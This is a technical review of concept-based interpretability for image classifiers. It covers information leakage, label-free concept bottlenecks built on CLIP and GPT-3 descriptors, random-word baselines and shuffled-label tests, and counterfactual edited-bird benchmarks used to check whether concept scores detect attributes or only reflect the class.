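
The small drops for the CEM do not by themselves mean that its scores ignore the evidence, because the scores are probabilities, and a probability near 1 can change very little even when the logit behind it changes a lot. If the logit falls from 7 to 3.5, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.971. Comparing parts is more informative, since this effect should apply to all of them. Blurring the right part lowered the score hardly more than blurring an unrelated one, which matches what Raman and colleagues found with masks. The CEM still changed its species prediction in almost a fifth of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen little sign of why.

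The patch model's scores do respond to blurring, but often to blurring of the head. Blurring the head lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts, while blurring the corresponding part lowered it by 0.135 for the other concepts. Small patches guarantee that a score comes from one place in the image, but the training labels determine where that is.

### Measuring leakage in bits

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) define leakage as the information that the predicted scores $\hat{c}$ give about the class $y$ when one already has the true concept labels $c$:

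$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the true concepts are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the scores are known too. If the scores add no information about the class, the two terms are equal and the leakage is zero.

For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of zebra, tiger, horse and lion photographs, with every zebra and tiger labelled "striped" and no horse or lion given that label. The label leaves two equally likely animals, so $H(y \mid c)$ is 1 bit. If the "striped" score is 0.95 for every zebra, 0.85 for every tiger, 0.15 for every horse and 0.05 for every lion, it identifies the animal, so the second term is zero and the leakage is 1 bit.

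Both terms have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues do so with two classifiers, where $q_b$ predicts the class from the true concepts and $q_a$ predicts it from the true concepts and the scores together. On $N$ new examples, the estimate is

$$\hat{I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_b(y_i \mid c_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_a(y_i \mid \hat{c}_i, c_i).$$

The classifiers' probabilities must be well calibrated: predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, should be right 80% of the time. Makonnen and colleagues calibrate the classifiers by rescaling their outputs before converting them into probabilities. If $q_a$ still predicts badly, perhaps because it has overfitted, the leakage estimate can be negative, even though true leakage is never below zero.

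They tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage, and the estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable classifier, while random forests often gave negative estimates. In a first test with jointly trained bottleneck models, also on artificial data, leakage fell as the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss rose. They have not tested the measure on photographs.

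On CUB, the measured leakage would depend on the choice of labels. A perfect species lookup outputs the class-level labels, so $\hat{c} = c$ and the leakage is zero. Those labels already identify the species, so $H(y \mid c)$ is zero and no model can have any leakage by this measure. The same holds for other measures that compare scores with labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) checks whether predicted concepts allow better class predictions than the true ones, starting with the concepts that correlate least with the class. A perfect lookup would show no difference there either.

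Image-level labels make it possible to detect the lookup. In the earlier animal example, a few photographs of each species are exceptions. Scoring every zebra and tiger 1 and every horse and lion 0 therefore leaks about 0.17 bits, because the score reveals the group even in photographs where the stripes do not.

### When is leakage necessary?

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (June 2026) that some leakage is useful and often unavoidable. A list of concepts is complete if the photograph adds almost no information about the class once the concepts are known ($I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$). Most real lists are incomplete. For example, a model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles, whatever else is on the list. For such a model to be accurate, the missing information has to reach $f$ by another route.

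Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the model's representation of each concept $i$ splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction would change, and a remainder $R_i$. Let $\hat{C}_{-i}$ be the representations of all the other concepts and $C_{-i}$ their true labels.

- Sufficiency: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. The remainders hold everything about the class that the true concepts leave out.
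- Localisation: $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. The part that a correction changes adds as much about the class as the true concept would.

To encourage sufficiency, the proposal adds a second class loss, calculated after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

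Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that nobody has a comparable way to enforce localisation, but expects localisation to arise as a by-product because a network that stores each concept in one place is simpler to learn.

The main experiments use a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed numbers alongside its 22 concept scores. With the extra loss, its species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unnamed numbers. The concept AUC was about 0.94 for both. Both models used the concepts in much the same way. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted concepts for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models with different random starts. Users could still improve the leaky model's predictions by correcting its concepts.

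Whether CUB meets the premise of incompleteness depends on the version of the labels:

| Labels | Do the concepts determine the species? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 112 concepts, class-level | yes | Each species has its own combination |
| 112 concepts, image-level | no | They support about 37.5% species accuracy |
| 22 concepts, class-level | no | Even with all 22 corrected, the independent model stays below the leaky one |

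This explains why sources disagree about whether the CUB dataset is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the 112-concept version as complete by construction, and *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) treats it the same way, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. CUB is complete if judged by its class-level labels, but not if judged by what annotators saw in each photograph. By the defence's own standard, therefore, incompleteness doesn't excuse a model trained on the usual 112 class-level labels.

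The two conditions are also easy to meet with those labels. A perfect species lookup outputs the true labels, so localisation holds exactly. Sufficiency also holds, because the remainders can't add any information to the labels. The lookup is therefore benign by this definition, even though none of its scores depends on the bird part it names.

With image-level labels, the conditions are a real test, and the audit's results for the CEM are mixed. Its hidden vectors predict species about as accurately as the model itself, which is roughly what sufficiency requires. Nobody has measured its localisation directly, but its visible scores alone predict species with 52% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the annotators' labels, so the extra class information is probably not confined to the remainders.

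The defence refutes the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct, but it does not address whether a score detects its concept. The AUC of 0.94 measures how well the scores match class-level labels, and a model that recognised the species and looked up its labels would also do well. Similar weights show how $f$ uses a score, but not what the score responds to. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, but predicting a wing's colour from the head is such a shortcut.

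Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that if two models both have partial explanations, the more accurate one is better. That is reasonable when the extra information is in 500 unnamed numbers, because a user can see that the named concepts don't fully explain the prediction. If the information is inside the "curved beak" score, the user gets a wrong explanation instead of a partial one.

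## Do concepts written from class names carry evidence of their own?

Few datasets besides CUB have human labels for hundreds of attributes, so many newer bottleneck models do without such labels. In these "label-free" models, a language model writes the concepts and an image-text model such as CLIP scores them.

### Where the concepts and scores come from

The designer first asks a language model about each class. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, for example, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 which visual features help distinguish each bird species in a photo. CLIP then turns the photo into a vector $v$ and the text of each concept into a vector $t_j$, and the concept's score is their cosine similarity, $s_j = \cos(v, t_j)$. Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores. Some label-free models train a concept layer on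 top of another network to imitate CLIP's scores, so they can explain a classifier other than CLIP.

The class gets into this process in two places. One is the list of concepts, because the language model sees only the class name and never a picture. The other is the score. CLIP summarises the whole photograph in one vector, so nothing ties the score for "long curved beak" to the beak. If $\mu_k$ is the average vector for photographs of species $k$, and all vectors have length one before averaging, the score splits into two parts:

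$$v \cdot t_j = \mu_k \cdot t_j + (v - \mu_k)\cdot t_j.$$

The first part is the same for every ibis photograph, even if a branch hides the beak, so only the second part can vary between them. The first part is probably large for this concept because CLIP was trained on captions, and people who write about ibises often mention their beaks.

An object's colour can also affect what CLIP names it. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected pictures of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours for *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*. CLIP named 81.0% of the pictures correctly in an ordinary test set and 51.3% in this one. It tended to mistake a yellow eggplant for something that is usually yellow, such as a lemon. Some of the new pictures are drawings, so colour may not explain the whole drop.

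### Taking the class name out of the prompt

A popular 2023 method uses written descriptions without training anything. It puts the class name and one descriptor into each prompt, as in "strawberry, which has green leaves", and chooses the class whose prompts are most similar to the picture on average. This improves accuracy, and the descriptors look like reasons for the answer.

In July 2026, Gare and colleagues tested how well the same GPT-3 descriptors classify images on their own by deleting the class name from every prompt. They also used ImageNet photographs to choose five words per class, first from the same pool of descriptors and then from a larger pool of attributes. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes.

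| Prompt | Photographs | Sketches | Sketches as a share of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% | 31.6% | 57% |
| Class name and GPT-3 descriptors | 59.5% | 33.8% | 57% |
| GPT-3 descriptors only | 15.5% | 9.6% | 62% |
| Five words from the same pool, chosen from images | 19.4% | 10.6% | 54% |
| Five words from the larger pool, chosen from images | 23.8% | 14.4% | 61% |

So most of the accuracy comes from the class name. But 15.5% is still 155 times what guessing would give, so the descriptors carry some evidence about the class.

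When the class name is present, the descriptors add at most 4.2 points, the difference between the first two rows. The drop from 59.5% to 15.5% doesn't measure this effect. Part of the 4.2-point gain comes from wording. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, the bare class name scored 49.4% and the name with descriptors scored 52.8%. Putting the name in a phrase such as "A photo of a strawberry", without descriptors, scored 51.3%.

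### What the second selection rules out

Choosing descriptors from the same GPT-3 pool with the help of images raised accuracy to 19.4%. Gare and colleagues therefore reject two explanations for the drop that don't involve the descriptors' origin. One is that CLIP can't score an attribute without a class name beside it, and the other is that the pool contains too few useful descriptions.

This shows that CLIP can get something from bare words, and that the pool contains better words for many classes than the ones GPT-3 assigned to them. However, the improvement recovers only 3.9 of the 44 lost points, so weak attribute scoring and a limited pool could still explain much of the rest. The pool did matter, because when Gare and colleagues removed the five-word limit and weighted the words, the same selection method reached 18.1% with GPT-3's pool and 45.5% with the larger one.

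Besides using images, the selection had the advantage of favouring words whose scores separate the classes, whether or not the words are true of the pictures. Gare and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the class from the attribute scores, and kept the words with the largest weights for each class. If CLIP scored "wooden" higher for violins than for anything else, "wooden" would be a good choice even if its score was also high for a plastic violin. Better accuracy with these words is therefore not evidence that their scores detect what the words name.

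### Strawberries that are not red

GPT-3's descriptors for a strawberry include "small, red fruit", but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing. Gare and colleagues chose words from the sketches instead and got descriptions such as "heart-shaped" and "dotted", which fit the drawings much better.

They conclude that descriptors written from class names mislead specifically when the pictures are unusual. That is clearly true of "red" here, but the table's averages don't show a general effect. GPT-3's descriptors keep 62% of their accuracy on sketches, slightly more than the class name does. The table also can't show the benefit of choosing words from sketches, because Gare and colleagues chose the words from photographs and reused them for sketches.

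A colourless strawberry can test whether the "red" score is a class proxy. If the score stays high, it is following the fruit, but if it drops, it is responding to colour and the mistake is in GPT-3's list. Gare and colleagues found that the sketches had higher average scores for "colorless" and "gray", and lower scores for colours, than ordinary ImageNet pictures. Both datasets contain the same classes, so scores that depended only on class should have stayed about the same. CLIP's colour scores therefore contain some information about colour itself, at least when the difference is as large as that between a photograph and a line drawing.

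### Random words in place of descriptions

Researchers had reasons to doubt written descriptors before 2026. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the class name in each prompt and replaced the description with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters. Over eight datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 57.34% with an ordinary prompt, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptors and 58.57% with the random text.

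This is probably because each prompt gives a slightly different vector for the same class name, and averaging them reduces the influence of any one wording. Roth and colleagues also gave every class the same random selection of GPT-3 descriptors. Average accuracy was still 58.16%, even though these descriptors contained nothing specific to any class. Accuracy fell when they scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average, although one would expect a good match to help if the descriptions mattered.

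The descriptors did beat random text in some tests, by 0.2 and 0.6 points with two other versions of CLIP and by 0.8 points on a dataset of textures. Roth and colleagues also found that combining descriptors with random text could work better than random text alone.

Yan and colleagues trained a linear layer to recognise CUB's species from CLIP's scores for 512 phrases, each made of one to five random English words without class names. It was as accurate as a layer trained on scores for 512 GPT-3 attributes. Using 256 random phrases made little difference, but with 64 the accuracy dropped sharply and the GPT-3 attributes were much better.

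### Why enough arbitrary words recover the class

A score is a projection of the image's vector onto the direction of a text. Suppose the vector has $D$ numbers and there are $K$ texts. If $T$ is the table whose rows are the text vectors, the scores are $s = Tv$. When at least $D$ of the rows are linearly independent, a matrix $T^{+}$ exists that undoes the projection, so $v = T^{+}s$. For any classifier weights $w$,

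$$w \cdot v = w \cdot (T^{+}s) = (w^\top T^{+})\, s.$$

Any linear classifier that works on CLIP's vectors therefore has an exact copy that works on the scores, whatever the texts mean.

For example, suppose the image vector has two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and $x$ alone separates zebras from horses. Let the text vectors be $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "pizza" and $(0.6, -0.8)$ for "umbrella". Then

$$0.8\, s_{\text{pizza}} + 0.6\, s_{\text{umbrella}} = x.$$

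A linear layer with these weights can recognise zebras perfectly, but its explanation will be that the picture shows a lot of pizza and some umbrella. If "striped" and "hoofed" were in the same two positions, the layer would make the same predictions and the explanation would sound convincing.

Yan and colleagues used a version of CLIP whose vectors have 512 numbers, which is why 512 random phrases were enough. They suggest that the random phrases worked because their vectors are nearly perpendicular. In theory, the vectors only need to be linearly independent, but similar texts cause problems in practice. They also tried phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", whose scores are almost the same for every picture, so a layer would have to magnify tiny differences between them. These phrases did worse than random words when many were used, but better when few were used, presumably because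 wing colours are related to birds.

With fewer texts than dimensions, part of the vector is lost. $K$ random directions in $D$ dimensions keep on average $K/D$ of its squared length, which is an eighth for 64 phrases. The class can still be recovered, since 199 numbers are usually enough to separate 200 species. This fits the finding that 256 random phrases did about as well as 512.

Gare and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with a version of CLIP whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. A linear layer was 73.1% accurate on those vectors, 71.1% on scores for 1,024 real attributes, and 65.4% on scores for random strings. They see the 5.7-point gap between real attributes and random strings as evidence that meaning matters. The gap may also arise because the random strings have similar vectors, which would make the original vector harder to recover in training.

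High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts are right when the list is large, or when the designer chose a short list for its accuracy. Yan and colleagues learned 32 directions that separated the bird species well, then picked the GPT-3 attribute closest to each direction. A linear layer on the scores for these 32 attributes identified species with 60.3% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for the same kind of layer on all 312 human labels. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the human labels. Graded scores can also hold more detail than yes-or-no labels. Another likely cause is that each score reflects the whole bird.

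### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

To recover the original vector, the linear layer has to combine many scores. Limiting how many it can use for one decision makes that harder, and also makes the explanation short enough to read. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) define a measure for this, the number of contributing concepts. The contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign:

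$$u_{k,r} = |s_k\, W_{k,r}|.$$

The measure counts how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, then averages that count over pictures and classes. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first two reach 90% and the first three reach 96%, so the count is three.

The limit on contributing concepts substantially affects the accuracy of label-free models. De Santis and colleagues tested one on CUB, and with five contributing concepts it identified species with 58.1% accuracy. Its accuracy averaged 71.1% over limits from five to 30, close to the 76.7% of the ordinary classifier it was built on.

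However, a limit does not help if one concept's score is enough to identify the class. VLG-CBM, another bottleneck model, uses an object detector to label pictures for concepts that a language model wrote. To save time, the original version looks for each concept only in pictures of the classes for which the language model suggested it. Pictures from all other classes are automatically labeled as lacking the concept, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning its class. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the model still came close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy using only one or two of these phrases per decision.

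When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every picture, accuracy fell sharply for both random and real concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random ones, as long as the limit was strict. They acknowledge that random words still did far better than chance under their limits, so the limit only reduces the problem.

### Shuffling the concept labels

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) tested several bottleneck models by training them on concept labels from the wrong pictures, so a photograph of a tractor might get the labels of a rose. These labels contain no information about the picture or its class, so a model that depends on them should do no better than chance. Park used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts that CLIP had labelled.

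| Model | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary bottleneck with yes/no concepts | 62.0% | 1.0% |

The label-free model's concepts did not have to mean anything, because its concept layer computes hundreds of different projections of a good image vector, and training on wrong labels only changes which projections it computes. The model then rescales each concept's scores to the same spread, which enlarges small differences between pictures before they reach the final layer.

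For this test, Park had to turn off the label-free method's check that drops any concept whose score fails to match CLIP's, because it would have removed every shuffled concept. So a designer who kept the check on would notice labels as bad as these. The result still means that a label-free model's accuracy is no evidence for its concept names.

Park concludes that the models with yes/no concepts show no sign of leakage in these tests, but this doesn't mean their scores detect the concepts. As with probes, shuffling labels across all pictures also removes the labels' link to the class, so a class lookup would fall to 1% too. Swapping complete sets of labels between classes would be a better test for a class lookup.

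A second test points to the same weakness in the label-free model. When Park replaced 50 of its concept scores with typical values for the correct label, each averaged over many training pictures, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2%. The same corrections raised the yes/no model's accuracy from 62.0% to 64.0%. Some of the label-free model's loss may come from replacing precise scores with rough averages. Either way, a user who corrected that model would tend to make it less accurate.

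### When the discovered concepts are nearly class names

If the problem comes from writing concept lists from class names, one remedy is to find the concepts before choosing the classes. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for a large, general collection of captioned pictures. They named each dictionary feature after the closest of 20,000 common English words, again by cosine similarity, then trained a linear layer to predict classes from the features.

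The most important concepts were often examples or close relatives of the class. For Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds, the five main concepts for land birds included "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow", and those for water birds included "gull" and "ducks". For pictures of glaciers, they included "alps" and "everest". These names may well be accurate, but they are close to circular as explanations, because "a land bird because it is a sparrow" doesn't explain how the model recognised a sparrow.

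Removing such features can make a model worse. In the Waterbirds training pictures, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, so a model can learn the background instead of the bird. When Rao and colleagues removed the bird concepts and left ones such as "forest" and "beach", accuracy on land birds over water fell from 71.3% to 28.5%. When they kept only the bird concepts, it rose from 71.3% to 86.6%.

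One can also remove a word from the vocabulary without changing the features. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge", two features that had been named "bridge" were renamed "prague" and "lisbon". The features still responded to the same pictures, so the change only made their names less accurate.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed every class name from their list of concepts, along with the words in each name, its synonyms, its broader categories and other species of the same kind. For the class "tiger shark", this excludes "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal". Their model was still 73.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the classifier it was built from.

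The high accuracy follows largely from how the model works. The weight between a concept and a class is the similarity between the concept's text vector $c_j$ and the class name's text vector $u$. The score for the class is therefore

$$\sum_j (v \cdot c_j)(c_j \cdot u) = v^\top \Big(\sum_j c_j c_j^\top\Big) u.$$

If the concept vectors spread evenly in all directions, the matrix in the middle is a multiple of the identity. The sum is then proportional to $v \cdot u$, the direct similarity between the picture and the class name. As Sammani and colleagues point out, this recovers the original classifier. Thousands of words that have nothing to do with sharks can together reproduce the similarity to "tiger shark", so deleting a few obviously related words changes little.

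The class name also remains in the concept scores. Sammani and colleagues train a small network to place each picture near the text vectors of the classes that the original classifier predicts for it. A picture of a scorpion lands near the word "scorpion", and so also near words close to it in meaning. In one of their examples, the concepts explaining a scorpion include being venomous, which can't be seen in a photograph. In another, the main concept for a dumbbell is a lifting arm. They take this as a sign that the classifier learned to expect an arm, because most training photographs of dumbbells show one. That may be right, but "dumbbell" and "lift" are also close in meaning, which would give the same result without any arm in the picture. Comparing the lifting-arm score for dumbbells in someone's hand with the score for dumbbells on the floor would help distinguish the two explanations.

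De Santis and colleagues tell GPT-4.1 not to name dictionary features after classes. More usefully, they also treat each name as a guess. For each concept, GPT-4.1 checks up to about 1,000 pictures from many classes, and a new concept layer learns from those answers. This tests the name against the pictures, although the layer can still learn to predict the answers from the class. The answers are also imperfect. On CUB, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time when it judged 25 pictures at once and 74.0% when it judged them one by one, though some of the disagreements are probably the annotators' mistakes.

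## What happens when one attribute changes and the class stays the same?

The test with the colourless strawberry works for any concept that someone can change without changing the class. For example, one could edit a photograph of a blue jay to make its crown yellow. The original and the edited picture are a counterfactual pair, which means they differ in one concept and match in everything else, including the class. A score that detects yellow crowns should rise after the edit, while a class proxy should stay the same because the bird is still a blue jay.

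Edited pictures are most useful where within-class tests can't be run, because those tests need photographs of one species with and without the concept, and real blue jays don't have yellow crowns. Editing the crown to yellow also tests more than covering it does, because a yellow crown contradicts the colour the species would suggest, while covering the crown only removes evidence of its colour.

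### Setting a concept instead of selecting for it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect as the average change in a model's output when someone switches a concept on and holds all else fixed. For an output $f$, an image $I$ and a yes/no concept $C$, it is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)].$$

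The notation $do(C=1)$ means setting the concept to 1 in every image, whatever its original value. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't, and these usually differ in class too. *LIBERTy* (2026) also defines the effect for a single input, estimated by subtracting the model's output for the original from its output for the edited version.

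Suppose a "striped" score is the sum of two parts: 0.2 if stripes are visible, and 0.8 if the animal is a zebra or a tiger. The causal concept effect of stripes is only 0.2, because adding or removing them changes only the first part. But in the earlier collection of zebras, tigers, horses and lions, photographs with stripes would score 0.96 higher on average than photographs without them, which would make the score look like an excellent stripe detector.

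Goyal and colleagues showed the difference using generated pictures of a single bar. The class was the bar's direction, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green. They could recolour each bar exactly, so they knew the true effect of colour on each classifier.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
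|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 90% of the bars in one class and 10% in the other were red, the network still ignored colour, but colour had a TCAV score of 1.0. One would expect this error from a concept vector that contains class differences.

In this experiment $f$ was the class prediction, so the effect measured whether the classifier used colour. Using the concept score as $f$ instead would show what that score responds to.

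### Making birds that do not exist

Bader and colleagues built SUB to test concept scores in this way. It contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 CUB species. Each bird has one attribute, drawn from a set of 32, that its species normally lacks, such as a spotted breast on a cardinal. Simply asking an image generator for such a bird often fails. When they asked FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay.

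Bader and colleagues solved this by generating two pictures together, both starting from the same random noise. A diffusion generator removes some of the noise at each step, guided by a text prompt. One prompt asks for the unusual bird, and the other for a bird on which the attribute is easy to generate, such as a brown thrasher with a spotted belly. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from each picture. Where the two predictions are most alike, the method replaces both with their average, and elsewhere it leaves them unchanged.

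The share of the picture tied together in this way, $\eta$, depends on the time $t$, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture):

$$\eta(t) = \left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{k} \quad \text{for } t_{\min} \le t \le t_{\max},$$

with $\eta = 1$ before this period and $\eta = 0$ after it. For colours, Bader and colleagues used $t_{\max} = 0.9$, $t_{\min} = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. So the pictures begin fully tied, but the share falls to 21% by $t = 0.8$ and 3% by $t = 0.7$. At the end, the researchers keep the unusual bird and discard the other picture.

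Many attempts still failed, so Bader and colleagues filtered heavily. They kept only species that a bird classifier recognised in all 20 ordinary generated pictures of that species, and 45 attributes that a vision-language model could identify reliably in real photographs. That gave 1,485 pairings of species and attribute. They generated 500 pictures for each pairing, used the vision-language model to reject those without the new attribute, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the pairing.

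Volunteers then checked 40 pictures per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that the volunteers clearly saw in fewer than 90% of the pictures, along with pairings in which the rest of the bird had changed too much. This left 768 pairings. In a separate test, people picked the new attribute from a list 94.0% of the time.

The species were harder to recognise in the edited images than the attributes were. Volunteers found the bird recognisable more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only ten. Bader and colleagues accept this because their aim was to show attributes in new combinations, but it makes the test less reliable for detecting a species lookup. If an edited grebe looks like some other bird, a lookup will return that bird's attributes, which may include the one that was edited in.

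### What would a species lookup score?

Bader and colleagues gave each species an attribute that it normally lacks. A perfect species lookup would therefore always predict "absent" for the new attribute, finding it in 0% of the pictures. It would also predict "present" for the attribute that the new one replaced. Bader and colleagues compare the models with a chance level of 50%, which is the score for random guessing rather than for a species lookup.

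A model can also score near zero because it predicts "absent" for almost everything. The removed attribute helps distinguish this behavior from a lookup. The next table shows the share of pictures in which each predictor marks the new attribute and the removed one as present. The tests of bottleneck models cover the 17 substituted attributes that are also among the usual 112.

| Predictor | Reports the new attribute | Reports the removed attribute |
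|---|---|---|
| Perfect concept detector | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect species lookup | 0% | 100% |
| Always "absent" | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Independent bottleneck, class-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level labels | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent bottleneck, image-level labels | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint bottleneck, image-level labels | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% |
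| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

The two standard models trained on class-level labels predict the removed attribute more often than the one in the picture, although their concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs is about 97%. In one of Bader and colleagues' examples, a bottleneck model given a blue jay with a yellow crown predicts exactly the attributes listed for an ordinary blue jay.

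The separate networks have the lowest score for the new attribute, but they aren't looking up the species, because they never report the removed attribute either. They have probably learned that most attributes are absent from most birds. The same is probably true of models trained on labels that record the annotators' certainty instead of a plain yes or no. Those models reported the new attribute in 6 to 13% of pictures and the removed one in 6 to 8%.

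The concept embedding model's result is the best evidence of a response to the edit, but others repeated the test and did not reproduce it. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained six bottleneck models three times each. Their concept embedding model predicted the new attribute in 32.6% of pictures and the removed one in 47.7%. Its concept accuracy on CUB was 96%, against 81% for Bader and colleagues' version, so the two were probably trained quite differently. Across all six models, the rates were 28 to 34% for the new attribute and 39 to 50% for the removed one.

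These results are still far from those of a perfect lookup. The models may detect some attributes, or they may mistake the edited bird for another species. They may also predict some attributes more often than others whatever the picture shows, such as grey legs more often than pink ones. Separating these explanations requires each model's prediction for a picture of the same bird before the edit, and SUB has no such pictures.

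### The same birds with CLIP

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar image-text models, whose scores many label-free bottlenecks use. These models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". A random choice would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time, so the results aren't comparable with the bottleneck models' results.

The best model, EVA-CLIP, picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, five times the chance level, and the removed attribute 22.4% of the time. Its choices followed the edit more often than the species, but the species still influenced them. All six models tested showed this pattern, picking the new attribute in 39 to 47% of cases and the removed one in 18 to 27%. People picked the new attribute 92.4% of the time.

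### Before-and-after pairs for dictionary features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made the missing image pairs. For synCUB, they gave an image editor a bird picture and a second picture showing the desired attribute, and told it to change only that attribute. This produced 2,933 usable pairs. For synCOCO, they erased every instance of one kind of object, such as umbrellas, from everyday scenes and kept 2,534 pairs. They did not add objects because the results would look implausible, such as a car in place of a table.

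They used the pairs to test dictionary features from CLIP and DINOv2. They first matched each attribute with up to three features. They picked the feature whose activity best fit the attribute's labels, set aside the photographs it covered, and picked another for the rest, stopping early if the match no longer improved. The group counted as active when any of its features was active, and its matching score was the F1 between its activity and the labels. They then subtracted the average score of an untrained dictionary of the same size from the trained dictionary's average, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain features that match by chance.

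A group of class detectors can match an attribute very well without detecting it. In the four-animal collection, a zebra feature and a tiger feature would together match "striped" with an F1 of 0.975, even though neither detects stripes. The limit of three features makes a high score harder to reach for attributes shared by many species, but one feature may cover a whole family, such as gulls.

The edited pairs can expose such a group. Let $z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active before the edit and 0 if not, and let $\hat z_i$ be the same after the edit. For a group of features $G$, the response to one edit is

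$$\delta_G = \max_{i \in G} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in G} z_i.$$

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, is the average response of the groups for the added attributes minus the average response of the groups for the removed ones:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

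For example, suppose ten image pairs each show a bird before and after an edit that turns its plain breast into a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in six pairs, off in one, and stays the same in three, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = (6-1)/10 = 0.5$. The "plain" group switches off in four pairs and on in one, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = (1-4)/10 = -0.3$. The score is $0.5 - (-0.3) = 0.8$, out of a possible 2. If both groups only followed the species, neither would change and the score would be 0. synCOCO's edits only remove things, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0 and the best possible score is 1.

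For the concept "sports ball", the four pictures that most strongly activated the matched feature were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. The feature may therefore detect tennis rather than balls, and an edit is needed to test this. If someone erases the ball from a tennis picture, a ball detector should switch off and a tennis detector should stay on.

### Better matches, worse responses

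Klotz and colleagues compared four kinds of sparse autoencoder with 128 to 4,096 features. One kind, TopK, kept only the 32 largest entries for each picture. With CLIP activations from CUB, the matching score of TopK dictionaries rose as they grew to 2,048 features, but their perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Features in the larger dictionaries therefore fitted the labels better but responded less to changes in the birds.

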